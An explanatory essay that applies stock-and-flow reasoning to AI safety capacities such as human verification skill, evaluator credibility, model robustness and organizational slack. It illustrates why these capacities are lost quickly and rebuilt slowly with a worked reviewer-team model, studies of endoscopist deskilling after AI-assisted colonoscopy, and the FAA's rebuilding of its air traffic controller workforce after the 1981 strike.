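# Why AI safety capacities can be lost quickly and rebuilt slowly

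## Stocks, flows and why repair can take longer than loss

AI safety is the work of keeping artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm through error, misuse or behaviour their developers did not intend. Much of this work depends on capacities that people build up over years. Reviewers learn to spot dangerous mistakes, a testing institute earns a reputation for sound results, developers train a model to keep refusing harmful requests under pressure, and an organization keeps some staff free to fix problems. These capacities can decline within days or months, and rebuilding them often takes longer. System dynamics, a method for studying change over time that began with the engineer Jay Forrester at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), provides simple terms for examining why.

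### Stocks and flows

A stock is a quantity that accumulates and can be measured at a single moment, such as the water in a bathtub, the money in an account or the number of qualified reviewers in a team. A flow is the rate at which a stock gains or loses. In the bathtub, the tap supplies the inflow and the drain carries the outflow. The water level rises when the inflow exceeds the outflow, falls when the outflow exceeds the inflow, and stays constant when they are equal, even though water keeps running through.

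Donella Meadows builds her primer *Thinking in Systems* on stocks and flows. She describes a stock as the memory of all the flows into and out of it, and she observes that people notice inflows more readily than outflows. For example, a company can enlarge its workforce by losing fewer people as well as by hiring more.

Sterman (2009), in *Stocks and Flows*, gives two tests for telling stocks from flows. The first is to check the units. If a stock is measured in people, its flows must be measured in people per month or per year. The second is to imagine that time stops. Anything an observer could still count is a stock. A photograph of an office shows how many reviewers work there but not how fast they are leaving, so a team can have a healthy headcount on one day and still be shrinking quickly. Sterman also counts beliefs as stocks, though a photograph can't show them. His example is a traveller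 who has one bad flight, never uses the airline again, and so keeps a low opinion of it even if the service has improved.

Managers can change a flow abruptly, but the stock responds only gradually. As Meadows writes, "A stock takes time to change, because flows take time to flow." A laboratory can double its hiring budget overnight and still have the same number of experienced people the next morning.

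### Four safety stocks

A safety stock is a stock that a safety arrangement draws on. Inventory managers use the phrase for spare goods kept in case a delivery is late. A better word for that is "reserve", meaning stock above present need that keeps a requirement satisfied until new stock arrives. Four safety stocks matter especially for AI.

Verification capacity is people's ability to detect a specified kind of error without the automated checker they normally use. A group of programmers has it if they can still find a security hole in AI-written code when the scanning tool is down. Evaluator credibility is the degree to which developers, governments and the public rely on the results of an evaluator or a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks). A ministry relies on that credibility when it postpones buying a model because of an institute's report, without repeating the tests itself. Robustness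 is the degree to which a model's safe behaviour persists under further training, unusual inputs or deliberate attack. For example, a robust chatbot still refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent after a customer has retrained it on harmless sales conversations. Organizational slack is staff time and other resources not committed to current output. A laboratory has some if two of its ten test engineers can spend a week repairing a faulty test environment without any deadline slipping.

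The bathtub analogy fits some of these capacities better than others. Reviewers are easy to count, but their number is a poor measure of what they can detect. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026), which models the skill people need when an automated check fails, argues that neither reviewer headcount nor promises of future retraining can substitute for the capacity itself. Slack behaves like a stock even though it is measured in hours per week, because the spare time in a team's schedule lasts until somebody changes it. Credibility depends on what other people believe, so an evaluator can improve its methods and still have to wait for its audience to notice.

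The comparison fits robustness least well. A model's parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) don't change while they are stored on a disk. Robustness falls when somebody trains the model further, and a new attack can reveal that it was lower all along than the developer believed.

### Why loss can outrun repair

The structure of a bathtub does not make it empty faster than it fills. *Beginner Modeling Exercises Section 4* (Coronado, 1996), a teaching paper from MIT, shows this with a sink. A tap adds 30 cubic centimetres of water a second and a tenth of the water drains away each second, so the volume settles at 300 cubic centimetres. Whether the sink starts at 500 or 100, the gap between its volume and 300 halves about every seven seconds. If recovery is slower than loss, something beyond this basic structure must explain the difference, and there are four separate causes that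 can.

A shock can remove stock at once, but inflow is limited in every period. Forty reviewers can resign in one month, and hardly any employer can find forty good replacements in the next. More money raises this limit by less than one might hope. In *Asset Stock Accumulation and Sustainability of Competitive Advantage*, Dierickx and Cool (1989) argue that firms struggle to copy a successful rival partly because of "time compression diseconomies", meaning that twice the effort for half the time yields less than the original effort over the whole time. For example, students in a one-year business degree may not learn as much as students in a two-year one, even if the school doubles everything except the time. In *Diseconomies of Time Compression*, Costa, Cool and Dierickx (2018) used a stock-and-flow simulation to trace these diseconomies to features of the building process, including the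 length of its cycle and the limits on how much an organization can absorb.

Trust is an extreme case because it can't be bought. Dierickx and Cool say that customers' trust comes from a history of honest dealings. An evaluator that has lost its credibility can double its budget and publish twice as many reports, but it still needs a record of sound results long enough for outsiders to judge.

Additions also arrive late. Lead time is the delay between starting to rebuild a stock and the first usable addition to it, and for skilled people it consists mostly of recruitment and training. Sterman points out that every delay contains a stock, such as the letters in transit between posting and delivery. People who have accepted a job but cannot yet review anything alone are a similar stock. If there are none when the shock comes, the team gains no new independent reviewers until recruits have been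 trained, and ordinary losses continue in the meantime. In *A Brief Visit to the Systems Zoo*, a later chapter of her primer, Meadows warns that an employer expanding a workforce must hire fast enough to also replace those who quit during the hiring.

Her main example in that chapter is a car dealer whose sales rise by 10%. The dealer averages five days of sales before she believes the change, makes up a third of the shortfall with each order, and waits five days for the factory to deliver. Her lot empties further while the larger orders are on their way. When they arrive together, she has too many cars and cuts back too far, and her stock swings up and down for weeks. If she corrects shortfalls over two days instead of three, the swings get much worse. If she takes six days, they almost disappear. Correcting a shortfall too quickly can cause the same overshoot in any stock with a long lead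 time. A manager who keeps hiring at full speed until every desk is filled will still have a year's worth of surplus trainees in the pipeline.

Rebuilding review capacity can take time from the experts who are already in short supply. Novices learn to review by working beside experts, who review less while they teach, so the more people a depleted team takes on, the less it can check in the meantime. A small team can also teach fewer people than a large one, so the inflow falls with the stock. Dierickx and Cool use the term "asset mass efficiencies" for the general pattern, in which a firm adds to a stock more easily when it already has a lot of it. They add that one stock may depend on another. Verification capacity and slack seem to be linked in this way, because training needs free hours and a team that has just lost people has few. In bad cases, the stock falls so low that the inflow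 no longer replaces losses, and it keeps falling even after the original pressure has gone.

The last cause is that demand may grow while the stock is being rebuilt, so that returning to the old level is no longer enough. If an organization has twice as many AI-written documents to check as before the shock, it needs a team twice the old size.

Whether repair takes longer than loss has to be tested for each stock, and there are good reasons to expect exceptions. Dierickx and Cool say in a footnote that many processes of accumulation lack the properties they describe. Meadows stresses that slow change can be protective, since a population that has learned many skills does not forget them at once, and the lag gives people time to try a policy and revise it. Automation also does not have to reduce human skill. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* allows that human and automated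 checks may complement each other and that training may replace the practice that routine work no longer gives. Its result that machines displace skill holds only if a more precise automated checker lowers the value of an extra unit of human skill. A developer who has kept a copy of a model's earlier parameters can also restore lost robustness by reloading them, which takes far less time than the original training did, but this does not protect against attacks that also worked on the earlier version.

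A fair test needs to measure the stock the same way before the shock, at its lowest point and afterwards. It also needs a record of how much effort went into the repair, because we can't tell how quickly a stock could have been rebuilt if nobody tried.

### A worked example: a team of 100 reviewers

A small model shows how much some of these causes matter. Let S be the number of qualified reviewers and t the time in years. The team gains a constant number of recruits each year and loses a constant fraction a of its members. The rate of change of the stock is then

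dS/dt = inflow − aS

Suppose that a is 0.1 per year, a loss of 10% a year, and that the team hires 10 people a year. The team's size stays constant when gains equal losses, so 10 = 0.1 × S and S = 100. Now suppose 40 people leave in a single month. Ordinary hires and departures that month are each less than one person and roughly cancel, so rebuilding starts from S = 60.

*Hiring stays at 10 a year.* Call the gap G = 100 − S. Since the inflow of 10 equals 0.1 × 100, the equation becomes dS/dt = 0.1 × (100 − S), and the gap therefore shrinks by a tenth of itself per year:

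G = 40 × e^(−0.1t)

Half the gap remains when e^(−0.1t) = 1/2, which gives t = ln 2 / 0.1 = 0.693 / 0.1, or 6.9 years. The team then has 80 reviewers. Lecture slides on MIT OpenCourseWare define the half-life of such a process as the time in which half of the remaining gap disappears. The team reaches 90 after a second half-life and 95 after a third, nearly 21 years after the shock, but in this model it never quite reaches 100.

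Recovery is slow because hiring only slightly exceeds departures. Right after the shock, the team gains 10 people a year and loses 6, a net gain of 4 a year against a loss of 40 in a month. The manual for Vensim, a program for simulating such systems, describes a similar case in which 100 workers stay for ten years on average and the employer stops hiring. Half of them have left after about seven years, as the workforce shrinks towards zero. The team is growing back towards its original size, but its shortfall also takes about seven years to halve because the same fraction of people leaves each year.

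(The equation treats departures as continuous, so of any group of reviewers 90.5% remain after a year. That percentage is the survival rate. If exactly 90% remained, the half-life would be 6.6 years.)

*Hiring doubles to 20 a year.* The level at which gains equal losses is now 20 / 0.1 = 200. At the start the team is 140 short of it, so

S = 200 − 140 × e^(−0.1t)

The team is back at 100 when e^(−0.1t) = 100/140, which gives t = ln 1.4 / 0.1, or about 3.4 years. The half-life has not changed. Coronado draws the same conclusion from his sink, where a different constant inflow changes the equilibrium but not the pace of approach. The larger intake helps because the team is now growing towards 200 and passes 100 early on. Once the team reaches 100, the employer has to return to 10 hires a year, or the team will keep growing.

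*Hiring doubles, but training takes a year and the pipeline is empty.* For the first year nobody joins and the usual losses continue, which leaves 60 × e^(−0.1) = 54.3 reviewers. From then on 20 people a year complete their training. The distance to 200 is 145.7 at that point, so

S = 200 − 145.7 × e^(−0.1(t − 1))

Setting S to 100 gives t − 1 = ln 1.457 / 0.1, or about 3.8 years, so recovery takes about 4.8 years including the first year. The one-year training period therefore delays recovery by 1.4 years rather than one, because the team shrinks during that year. If 10 trainees had already been in the pipeline, as there normally would be at the old hiring rate, they would have joined during the first year and the team would have returned to 100 after about 4.1 years.

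The delay also means that the employer has to cut hiring while the team is still visibly short of people, which is hard to do. For the team to settle at 100 qualified reviewers, hiring has to fall back to 10 a year when only about 89 are at work, 3.8 years in.

Rebuilding takes longer if the model also accounts for the experts' limited time. If training is again immediate but every five reviewers can bring on only one new colleague a year, a full team of 100 can absorb the 20 recruits, but a team of 60 can absorb only 12. Gains are then 0.2 × S a year and losses are 0.1 × S, so the team grows by 10% a year. Growing from 60 to 100 takes ln(100/60) / 0.1, or 5.1 years, instead of 3.4.

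Growing demand can be a greater obstacle to recovery. In the case of 20 hires a year with no training delay, the team catches up after about 4.3 years if the number of reviewers needed rises by 2% a year from 100. If the number needed rises by 5% a year, the team never catches up. The shortfall narrows to about 11 people in the seventh year and then widens again.

These figures describe an imaginary team, and the model is too optimistic in two ways. It treats all reviewers as equal, although a newly trained reviewer is unlikely to match a colleague with fifteen years' practice. If the most experienced people left, headcount will recover before skill does. The model also leaves out that the loss fraction may rise after a shock, as those who remain take on the extra work. But an employer who persuades former reviewers to return could rebuild the team faster than any of these figures.

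### Depth of the fall, return of activity, recovery of the stock

People easily confuse how far a stock fell after a shock, how soon activity resumed, and when the stock recovered. In the example, the team fell from 100 to 60, or to 54 a year later if training takes a year. Reviewing could still resume on the next working day. Sixty people can pass as many documents a week as a hundred did if they work longer hours or read less closely, and a chart of weekly output would then show a short dip and a return to the old level. The number of reviewers would still take three to five years to recover, even if hiring doubled.

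The chart is misleading because output is a flow, and a flow can return to its old rate while the stock behind it is still low. Output can also stop while the stock is intact, as when an organization closes a testing programme for months pending an inquiry but keeps all its testers on staff. Recovery from a deep fall can also be quick, as in the case of the developer with a saved copy of the model.

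Recovery time is the time from the shock until the stock is back at a stated level, so it depends on which level is chosen. With hiring at the old rate, the example team takes 6.9 years to reach 80 and twice as long to reach 90, so two managers could honestly report very different recovery times for it. The level that matters depends on the task. If the work needs at least 60 qualified reviewers at all times, a team facing a year without additions has to begin that year with 66, a reserve of six, because about six reviewers will leave before the first trainees qualify. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* takes a similar approach to reserves. Its calculation starts from a chosen target and an assumed law of loss and replenishment, and it holds whether or not AI caused the stock to decline.

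## Doctors' unaided detection after AI assistance in colonoscopy

In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist examines the large bowel with a camera on a flexible tube, looking for growths on the bowel wall (polyps) and removing any that might turn into cancer. The type most likely to do so is the adenoma. Endoscopists' performance is usually measured by their adenoma detection rate, the percentage of examinations in which they find at least one. Higher rates are associated with fewer later cancers. Over the past decade, manufacturers have introduced AI software that marks possible polyps on the video during the examination. Some clinics use it only on certain days, so researchers can compare how many adenomas the same doctors find without it before and after they get used to having it. This comparison measures verification capacity fairly directly.

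### The fall from 28.4% to 22.4%

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared colonoscopies done without AI at four centres in Poland in roughly the three months before and the three months after each centre introduced AI assistance. All four introduced it between 25 November and 14 December 2021. The centres were taking part in a trial in which the date of the examination determined whether the patient received AI assistance. The software switched on and off automatically, so doctors could not choose when to use it. The researchers left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the introduction, to give the doctors time to become familiar with the software.

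The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 27.6 years of experience on average. Before AI was introduced, they found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, on days without AI, they found them in 145 of 648 (22.4%), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The rate fell at all four centres, and among doctors with enough examinations to compare, only four improved. When the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower after the introduction of AI. Detection of the most dangerous growths did not fall. Doctors found about 0.06 advanced adenomas per examination in both periods, and six cancers before and eight after. If doctors were missing more growths, the additional ones were probably mostly early, but cancers and advanced adenomas were too rare in this sample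 to rule out a moderate change.

### What a before-and-after comparison can show

The Polish study's before-and-after comparison can show that detection fell after AI arrived, but not that AI was the reason, because other things changed between the autumn and the winter. The study lacked the best safeguard, a group of similar centres that did not adopt AI in the same months. If detection had fallen at those centres too, AI was unlikely to be the cause.

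The doctors' workload grew after Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the four centres take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study, including those with AI, rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. A busier doctor may look less carefully. The time an endoscopist spends inspecting the bowel while withdrawing the camera would give some indication of this, but Budzyń and colleagues had no data on it.

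The patients also changed. Their median age fell from 62 to 59, which would lower the detection rate, while the proportion of men rose from 38% to 45%, which would raise it. The researchers could adjust for age and sex, but not fully for the reason each patient came in, which was unknown in 37% of cases. Patients from the waiting lists may also have differed in ways that nobody recorded. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, adds seasonal variation and longer trends as possible explanations. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, also warned against concluding that AI alone had caused the decline.

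When the doctors used AI in the second period, they found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a smaller share than they had found without it in the first. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have become less observant in general, with the software making up only part of the loss. After adjustment for other factors, the difference between the AI-assisted examinations and the original unaided ones was no longer statistically significant, so it can't show which explanation is right.

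Budzyń and colleagues prefer the explanation that the doctors had become less observant, and they infer from it that randomized trials may exaggerate the benefit of AI. Such trials usually measure the benefit against unaided examinations by doctors who also use AI, and using it may make those doctors worse without it. In Poland, the detection rate with AI (25.3%) looks like an improvement over the unaided rate of the same months (22.4%), but not over the rate before AI was introduced.

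Chance might also explain part of the pattern. The two centres with the highest detection rates at the start, 29.4% and 39.7%, had the largest falls. Unusually high rates tend to be followed by more ordinary ones, and Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could account for those falls. It is a weaker explanation for why rates fell at all four centres.

### Lost skill or changed habits

Even if AI did cause the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. They continued to practise without AI, performing 648 unaided colonoscopies in the second period, against 795 in the first, and the 648 excludes any among the first 100 examinations at each centre. Budzyń and colleagues argue that the skills of such experienced doctors are unlikely to change much within a few months. They use this point to dismiss other changes over time as an explanation, but it counts equally against the idea that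 three months of part-time AI use could reduce skills built over decades.

A change in attention seems more plausible. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who come to rely on a decision aid become less motivated and less focused when they work without it. They cite an eye-tracking experiment in which endoscopists moved their eyes less while AI was running, and a mammography study in which doctors detected less when they expected AI support. Neither study shows that these effects persist when doctors know the software is off.

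A 2025 letter by Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues, also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, describes a slower process they call "skill reallocation". When a tool reliably takes over part of a task, people practise that part less and give their attention to something else. An endoscopist might spend less effort scanning each frame for polyps and more on exposing hidden folds of the bowel. Van de Sande and colleagues consider this shift harmful only if the clinic fails to preserve the abilities it will need when the AI is absent or wrong. They recommend that clinics audit performance with and without AI separately and schedule regular practice with the software off.

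These explanations imply very different recovery times. A doctor who has only formed a habit of waiting for a mark on the screen might recover within a few days of working without the AI, but one who has lost the ability to recognize flat or faint growths would need practice with feedback.

In their reply to van de Sande and colleagues and other correspondents, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori described their work as generating a hypothesis rather than definitive conclusions. They said the field now needed rigorous trials to determine whether the effect was real. They also agreed with two of the correspondents, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov, that the loss might be greater for sessile serrated lesions, which are harder to see and were not counted in the study's detection rate.

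### Has anyone measured recovery?

The Polish centres were still using the AI software on other days, although the reply refers to a decline once AI was withdrawn. The study therefore does not show how quickly the doctors would have recovered if they had stopped using it.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), a Norwegian trial, followed 13 doctors at three clinics before, during and after a period of using AI. (Yuichi Mori worked on both studies.) Six had performed more than 1,000 colonoscopies and the other seven between 100 and 1,000. The analysis covered 5,013 examinations between November 2021 and June 2025. The researchers had expected the doctors to learn from AI and continue to find more polyps after it was removed.

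They found neither a lasting gain nor a loss. They measured the percentage of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm. This differs from the adenoma detection rate, so changes within each row of the following table are more informative than comparisons between Poland and Norway.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, but using it on other days | After removal of AI |
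|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% | Not measured |
| Pedersen and colleagues, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | Not measured | 27.2% |
| Pedersen and colleagues, less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | Not measured | 36.3% |

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may be temporary and may disappear after clinics remove the AI. This would reconcile the two studies, but neither shows it. The Norwegian doctors did not work without AI during the second period, so nobody knows whether their unaided detection had fallen. The experienced doctors did no better with the software than without it, and Pedersen and colleagues think some may have been reluctant to use it effectively, in which case they would have had little deskilling to recover from.

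The trial also can't rule out a moderate loss. For the experienced doctors, the 95% confidence interval runs from a 24% decrease in the odds of finding a polyp to a 12% increase. At the lower end, their detection rate would have dropped to about 23%, a fall nearly as large as the one in Poland. Three of the less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies after AI was removed, so their results are even less certain.

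Another study is evidence against deskilling. Okumura (2026), in *Reply to Henry and East*, defends a three-year study in which doctors worked both with and without AI, as in Poland, and kept up their unaided detection. Those with high detection rates even improved, and he thinks they may have learned skills from the software. Pedersen and colleagues point out that three years is long enough for doctors to improve for unrelated reasons, which could hide a loss. Okumura says the studies differ too much in length, population and method for definitive conclusions. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a review of new methods for finding precancerous growths, calls the evidence on deskilling inconsistent.

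As of early October 2026, no published study appears to have measured both a loss of unaided detection and its recovery in the same doctors. Such a study would need the Norwegian trial's three periods, with regular unaided examinations in each, and ideally a comparison group that never had AI. The Polish result is a warning that unaided detection may fall within months, but the time needed to restore it is unknown.

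### Experts who are out of practice

Concern about this kind of loss long predates AI in medicine. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described what she called the "ironies of automation". *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) explains that the more an automated system can do, the more its human operators lose the skills and awareness they need to step in, so they are least prepared when they are most needed. The paper applies this argument to people who supervise AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out many-step tasks with little human direction.

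According to *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, a review by Arthur and colleagues (1998) found that disuse harms performance on cognitive tasks and tasks requiring accuracy more than on physical ones. Casner and colleagues (2014) similarly found that airline pilots who relied on cockpit automation could still handle the controls fairly well but had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires. Checking AI output consists almost entirely of thinking, so it is probably among the skills that fade quickly.

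Long experience does not seem to prevent this kind of decline. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* describes another study, in which Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) tested 126 randomly selected airline pilots on a manual precision approach. Recent flight practice predicted their performance better than total flying experience did. This gives some hope that practice could restore the performance of veterans who have stopped practising, but it doesn't show that it would, because better pilots may also choose to fly manually more often.

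Older evidence suggests that people relearn faster than they learn. In 1885 the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus published experiments in which he memorized lists of nonsense syllables and timed how long he needed to memorize them again after a delay. Even after a month, relearning took about a fifth less time than learning had, a difference psychologists call "savings". An endoscopist who has done thousands of examinations would probably save a larger share of the original effort, because retention depends partly on the initial training and Ebbinghaus had barely learned each list before he put it aside. American regulators seem to assume that reactor operators also relearn quickly, since operators who miss required shifts can return after 40 hours of supervised work.

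This evidence weakens the case that skills must take longer to rebuild than to lose. If a doctor's detection declined over three months of AI use and recovered after three weeks of practice, for example, the recovery would be faster than the loss. But learning syllables is very different from detecting polyps, and nobody seems to have measured how long endoscopists or software reviewers take to regain lost skills.

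### Experts who have left

When an expert retires or resigns, the employer can't retrain her unless she agrees to return. Otherwise it must find someone with the same skills or train a newcomer, who lacks the residual memory that makes relearning fast. A new doctor would need about 28 years to gain the experience of the average endoscopist in the Polish study.

However, this exaggerates the delay for a narrowly defined skill. The less experienced Norwegian doctors had higher detection rates than their experienced colleagues in all three periods. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the less experienced doctors may have looked more carefully, or overestimated the size of the polyps. They also cite a study in which trainees found more adenomas than consultants did, and the trainees' detection rate stopped changing after the first 300 colonoscopies. A clinic that loses an experienced doctor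 may therefore need only a few hundred supervised examinations to replace her ability to spot adenomas, though replacing her judgement in rare and difficult cases could take far longer.

### Novices who never learned

A novice who has always had AI may perform well with it but lack the skill to work without it. In a 2026 experiment, Judith Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin had 52 software developers learn an unfamiliar programming library, a collection of ready-made code that programmers use in their own software. They randomly assigned some of the developers to work with AI assistance, then tested everyone without it.

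*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), which studies how people practise when AI is available, reports that developers who had used AI scored 17% lower on the test than those who had not, a gap of 0.738 standard deviations. They had not completed the task significantly faster. If the scores followed a bell curve, the average developer with AI did about as well as someone at the 23rd percentile of the group without it. Developers who delegated the work to the AI had the lowest scores.

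Random assignment makes this stronger evidence of cause than the Polish study, since the two groups should have differed only by chance before the task. But it concerns a different problem, because the developers learned less of a new skill rather than losing one they already had. The result doesn't show whether they would catch up later. It also suggests that how people use AI matters, since those who handed over the work did worst.

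Colonoscopy trainees have fared better so far. The less experienced doctors in Norway detected far more polyps with AI, and after it was removed they did no worse than before they had used it. In five randomized trials with 3,158 patients, AI also helped trainees and other less experienced endoscopists find more adenomas, according to *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists*. The paper's priority for future research is to find out how training with AI affects performance without it.

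### If junior work disappears

The consequences would be broader if employers used AI to replace their junior staff. Junior employees often do routine work that is worth little in itself but teaches them to recognize mistakes. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) model this problem in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* and call it the "Missing Junior Loop". In their model, people accumulate expertise by performing routine tasks, but AI makes automating those tasks cheaper than paying a beginner to do them. Fewer beginners then become experts, while the growing volume of AI output requires more people who can check it. Bainbridge observed in 1983 that automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have.

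The shortage would take years to appear. Suppose an organization has 100 experts, loses 10% of them each year, and normally replaces them with juniors who take five years to train. If it stops hiring juniors today, those already in training will keep the number of experts at 100 for five years. After seven years, the number will have fallen to 81. If the organization notices then and starts hiring again, the first new experts will qualify five years later, when only about 48 experts are left. The loss is gradual, but it is hard to repair because the organization discovers it so late.

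Catalini and colleagues argue that existing expertise is also at risk, because senior professionals have reason to turn what they know into training data for the systems that will replace them. They add that using one AI system to check another's work, in place of a human expert, can create false confidence because the two may share blind spots.

Catalini and colleagues' argument is theoretical, and its weakest step is the assumption that routine work is the only practical way to become an expert. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* cites research in which medical students learned certain skills better through simulation and deliberate practice than through traditional clinical training. Catalini and colleagues themselves expect AI-generated practice to shorten the time people need to master a field. An employer could therefore automate junior work and still train juniors,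 but it would have to pay for training that juniors used to get by doing that work.

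## Replacing an expert workforce: air traffic controllers after 1981, and AI conference reviewers

The US government lost most of its air traffic controllers within days, whereas an employer that stops training juniors loses its experts gradually. The controllers' union went on strike on 3 August 1981, and two days later President Reagan dismissed everyone who had not returned to work. *Recovery of the FAA Air Traffic Control Specialist Workforce, 1981-1992* (Broach, 1998), a volume of papers by government researchers, reports 10,438 strikers, while the Los Angeles Times (1989) reports 11,400 dismissals. The controllers' employer, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), spent more than a decade replacing them.

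Before the strike, the FAA had 16,244 controllers, of whom 3,039 were still in training and 13,205 were fully qualified, meaning they could work every position in their assigned area. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, later published two counts of the fully qualified controllers who remained after the dismissals. *Aviation Safety* (1986) gives about 3,400, and *Aviation Safety* (1991) gives 5,000. On either count, the FAA had lost more than 60% of its fully qualified controllers.

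### How the FAA kept aircraft flying

The FAA first reduced the work. Its restrictions cut air traffic by about 20%, and it merged sectors, the blocks of airspace that controllers watch. The number of sectors for aircraft flying between cities fell from 721 to 558. Merging sectors reduces the number of controllers needed, but each one has to watch a larger area.

The FAA also got more work out of its remaining staff. Overtime rose from about 377,000 hours in the last full fiscal year before the strike to 908,000 in 1985. That year, supervisors still spent over 35% of their time handling traffic, and almost half of them told GAO that this made it harder to supervise. The FAA also hired nearly 1,500 assistants, mainly for clerical tasks.

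Traffic recovered much sooner than the workforce. GAO studied 74 major facilities, which handled 26 million take-offs, landings and other operations in the first half of 1981 and over 28 million in the first half of 1985. Meanwhile, the number of fully qualified controllers at those facilities fell from 8,176 to 4,676, so operations per fully qualified controller rose by almost 90%. The increase was about 40% if we include trainees, who also handle traffic.

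The Flight Safety Foundation, an independent body that the FAA had asked to evaluate the system, concluded in January 1982 that it was as safe as before the strike. It recommended that the FAA keep the restrictions and let traffic grow only as staffing allowed. Four years later, it compared GAO's findings with its own and concluded that the system no longer provided the same level of safety. The later judgement relied on staffing records and questionnaires. Seventy percent of radar controllers said they had to handle too much traffic at peak times, but facility managers thought this was true of only 4% of them. Most respondents still rated the system's overall safety as adequate or better.

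### Headcount and fully qualified controllers

The table below combines counts that GAO published in 1986 and 1991. It leaves out supervisors and clerical assistants because the pre-strike figures do not include them.

| Date | Fully qualified | Not yet fully qualified | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 1981 | 13,205 | 3,039 | 16,244 |
| After the dismissals | 3,400 or 5,000 | Uncertain | About 6,700 |
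| September 1985 | 8,315 | 4,217 | 12,532 |
| 1988 | 9,858 | 4,579 | 14,437 |
| September 1990 | 10,824 | 4,198 | 15,022 |

By September 1985 the FAA had more trainees than before the strike, but only 63% as many fully qualified controllers. Three years later, its total controller workforce was 11% smaller than before the strike, and it had 25% fewer fully qualified controllers.

Official reports tended to obscure this difference. When the FAA reported its progress to Congress, it counted "operational controllers", a category that included trainees who could work only two positions. In April 1985 it testified that the centres controlling traffic between cities had 82% of their target number of operational controllers. Five months later, only 53% of the controllers at those centres were fully qualified, against a target of 75%.

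Congress also set a headcount target. GAO's *FAA Air Traffic Controller Staffing Issues* (June 1986) reported that the FAA was unlikely to reach its goal of 15,000 controllers by fiscal year 1987. GAO's *FAA Air Traffic Controller Staffing and Related Issues* (1987) confirmed that the FAA had reached the goal, but the agency's definition of the controller workforce included clerical staff and students at its training academy. The 1987 report also found that some facilities could not provide adequate coverage.

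In 1991 GAO described the workforce as essentially rebuilt, because the FAA had 17,226 controllers in September 1990. That figure includes 2,204 supervisors. Without them, the total was still 8% below its level before the strike, and the number of fully qualified controllers was 18% below. The 18% figure slightly exaggerates the loss of skill, because 761 of the controllers counted as not yet fully qualified had been fully qualified at another facility and were learning a new one. Counting them as fully qualified reduces the shortfall to 12%.

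The recovery time depends on which count of the remaining controllers is right. If 3,400 fully qualified controllers remained, the FAA had replaced half of its losses by September 1985, four years after the strike, but if 5,000 remained, it didn't reach that point until about early 1987. After nine years it had replaced between 71% and 76%. Progress slowed as the gap narrowed, just like in the earlier example of the imaginary team of reviewers.

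The date of full recovery is less clear. In 1991 the FAA was adding about 500 fully qualified controllers a year. At that rate, it would have closed the remaining gap of about 2,400 in 1995. According to the abstract of Broach's volume, the recovery was complete by mid-1992, when the FAA no longer needed to hire on a large scale, but according to its introduction, the rebuilding continued until mid-1995, when about 14,400 controllers were at work. More than nine in ten of them would have had to be fully qualified to match the 13,205 of July 1981. This is possible, because the FAA had hired few trainees since 1992.

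A return to the pre-strike number of controllers may also be the wrong test of recovery. The FAA believed it had employed too many before the strike, and in the mid-1980s it aimed for about 12,500. But airline operations at airports with FAA towers rose from about 10 million in 1981 to almost 13 million in 1990. By October 1991, the agency's updated standards called for a workforce of 18,300, according to GAO's *FAA Staffing* (1991).

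### Why training took so long

The FAA had plenty of applicants but struggled to predict who would succeed. Applicants took its aptitude test more than 400,000 times between 1981 and 1992, and the agency selected about 25,000 people based on their scores. Broach found that scores predicted how well recruits did at the academy. But in three of the four groups he examined, they poorly predicted who later qualified on the job, so the FAA could find that out only by training people.

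Many recruits failed at the academy, where a course lasting a few months served mainly to screen them. *FAA Academy Air Traffic Control Specialist Screening Programs & Strike Recovery* (Della Rocco, 1998) reports that the pass rate for those training to work at centres fell from 67% before the strike to 52% in the four years after it, while the rate for those training to work at airports fell from 74% to 68%. Before the strike, 70% of recruits had some experience of aviation or air traffic control, often from the armed forces, but afterwards only 35% did. Since experienced recruits passed more often, the drop in experience probably explains part of the decline in pass rates.

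Those who passed then trained at a control facility. About 35% of those at centres and 15% of those at airports failed or withdrew. Combined with the academy pass rate, the centre figure implies that only about a third of the recruits who started training for a centre became fully qualified at one (0.52 × 0.65 = 0.34). The FAA had originally planned to lose 35% of all its recruits. Those who failed at a facility usually did so 1 to 2.5 years after leaving the academy, so they had already taken up much of their instructors' time.

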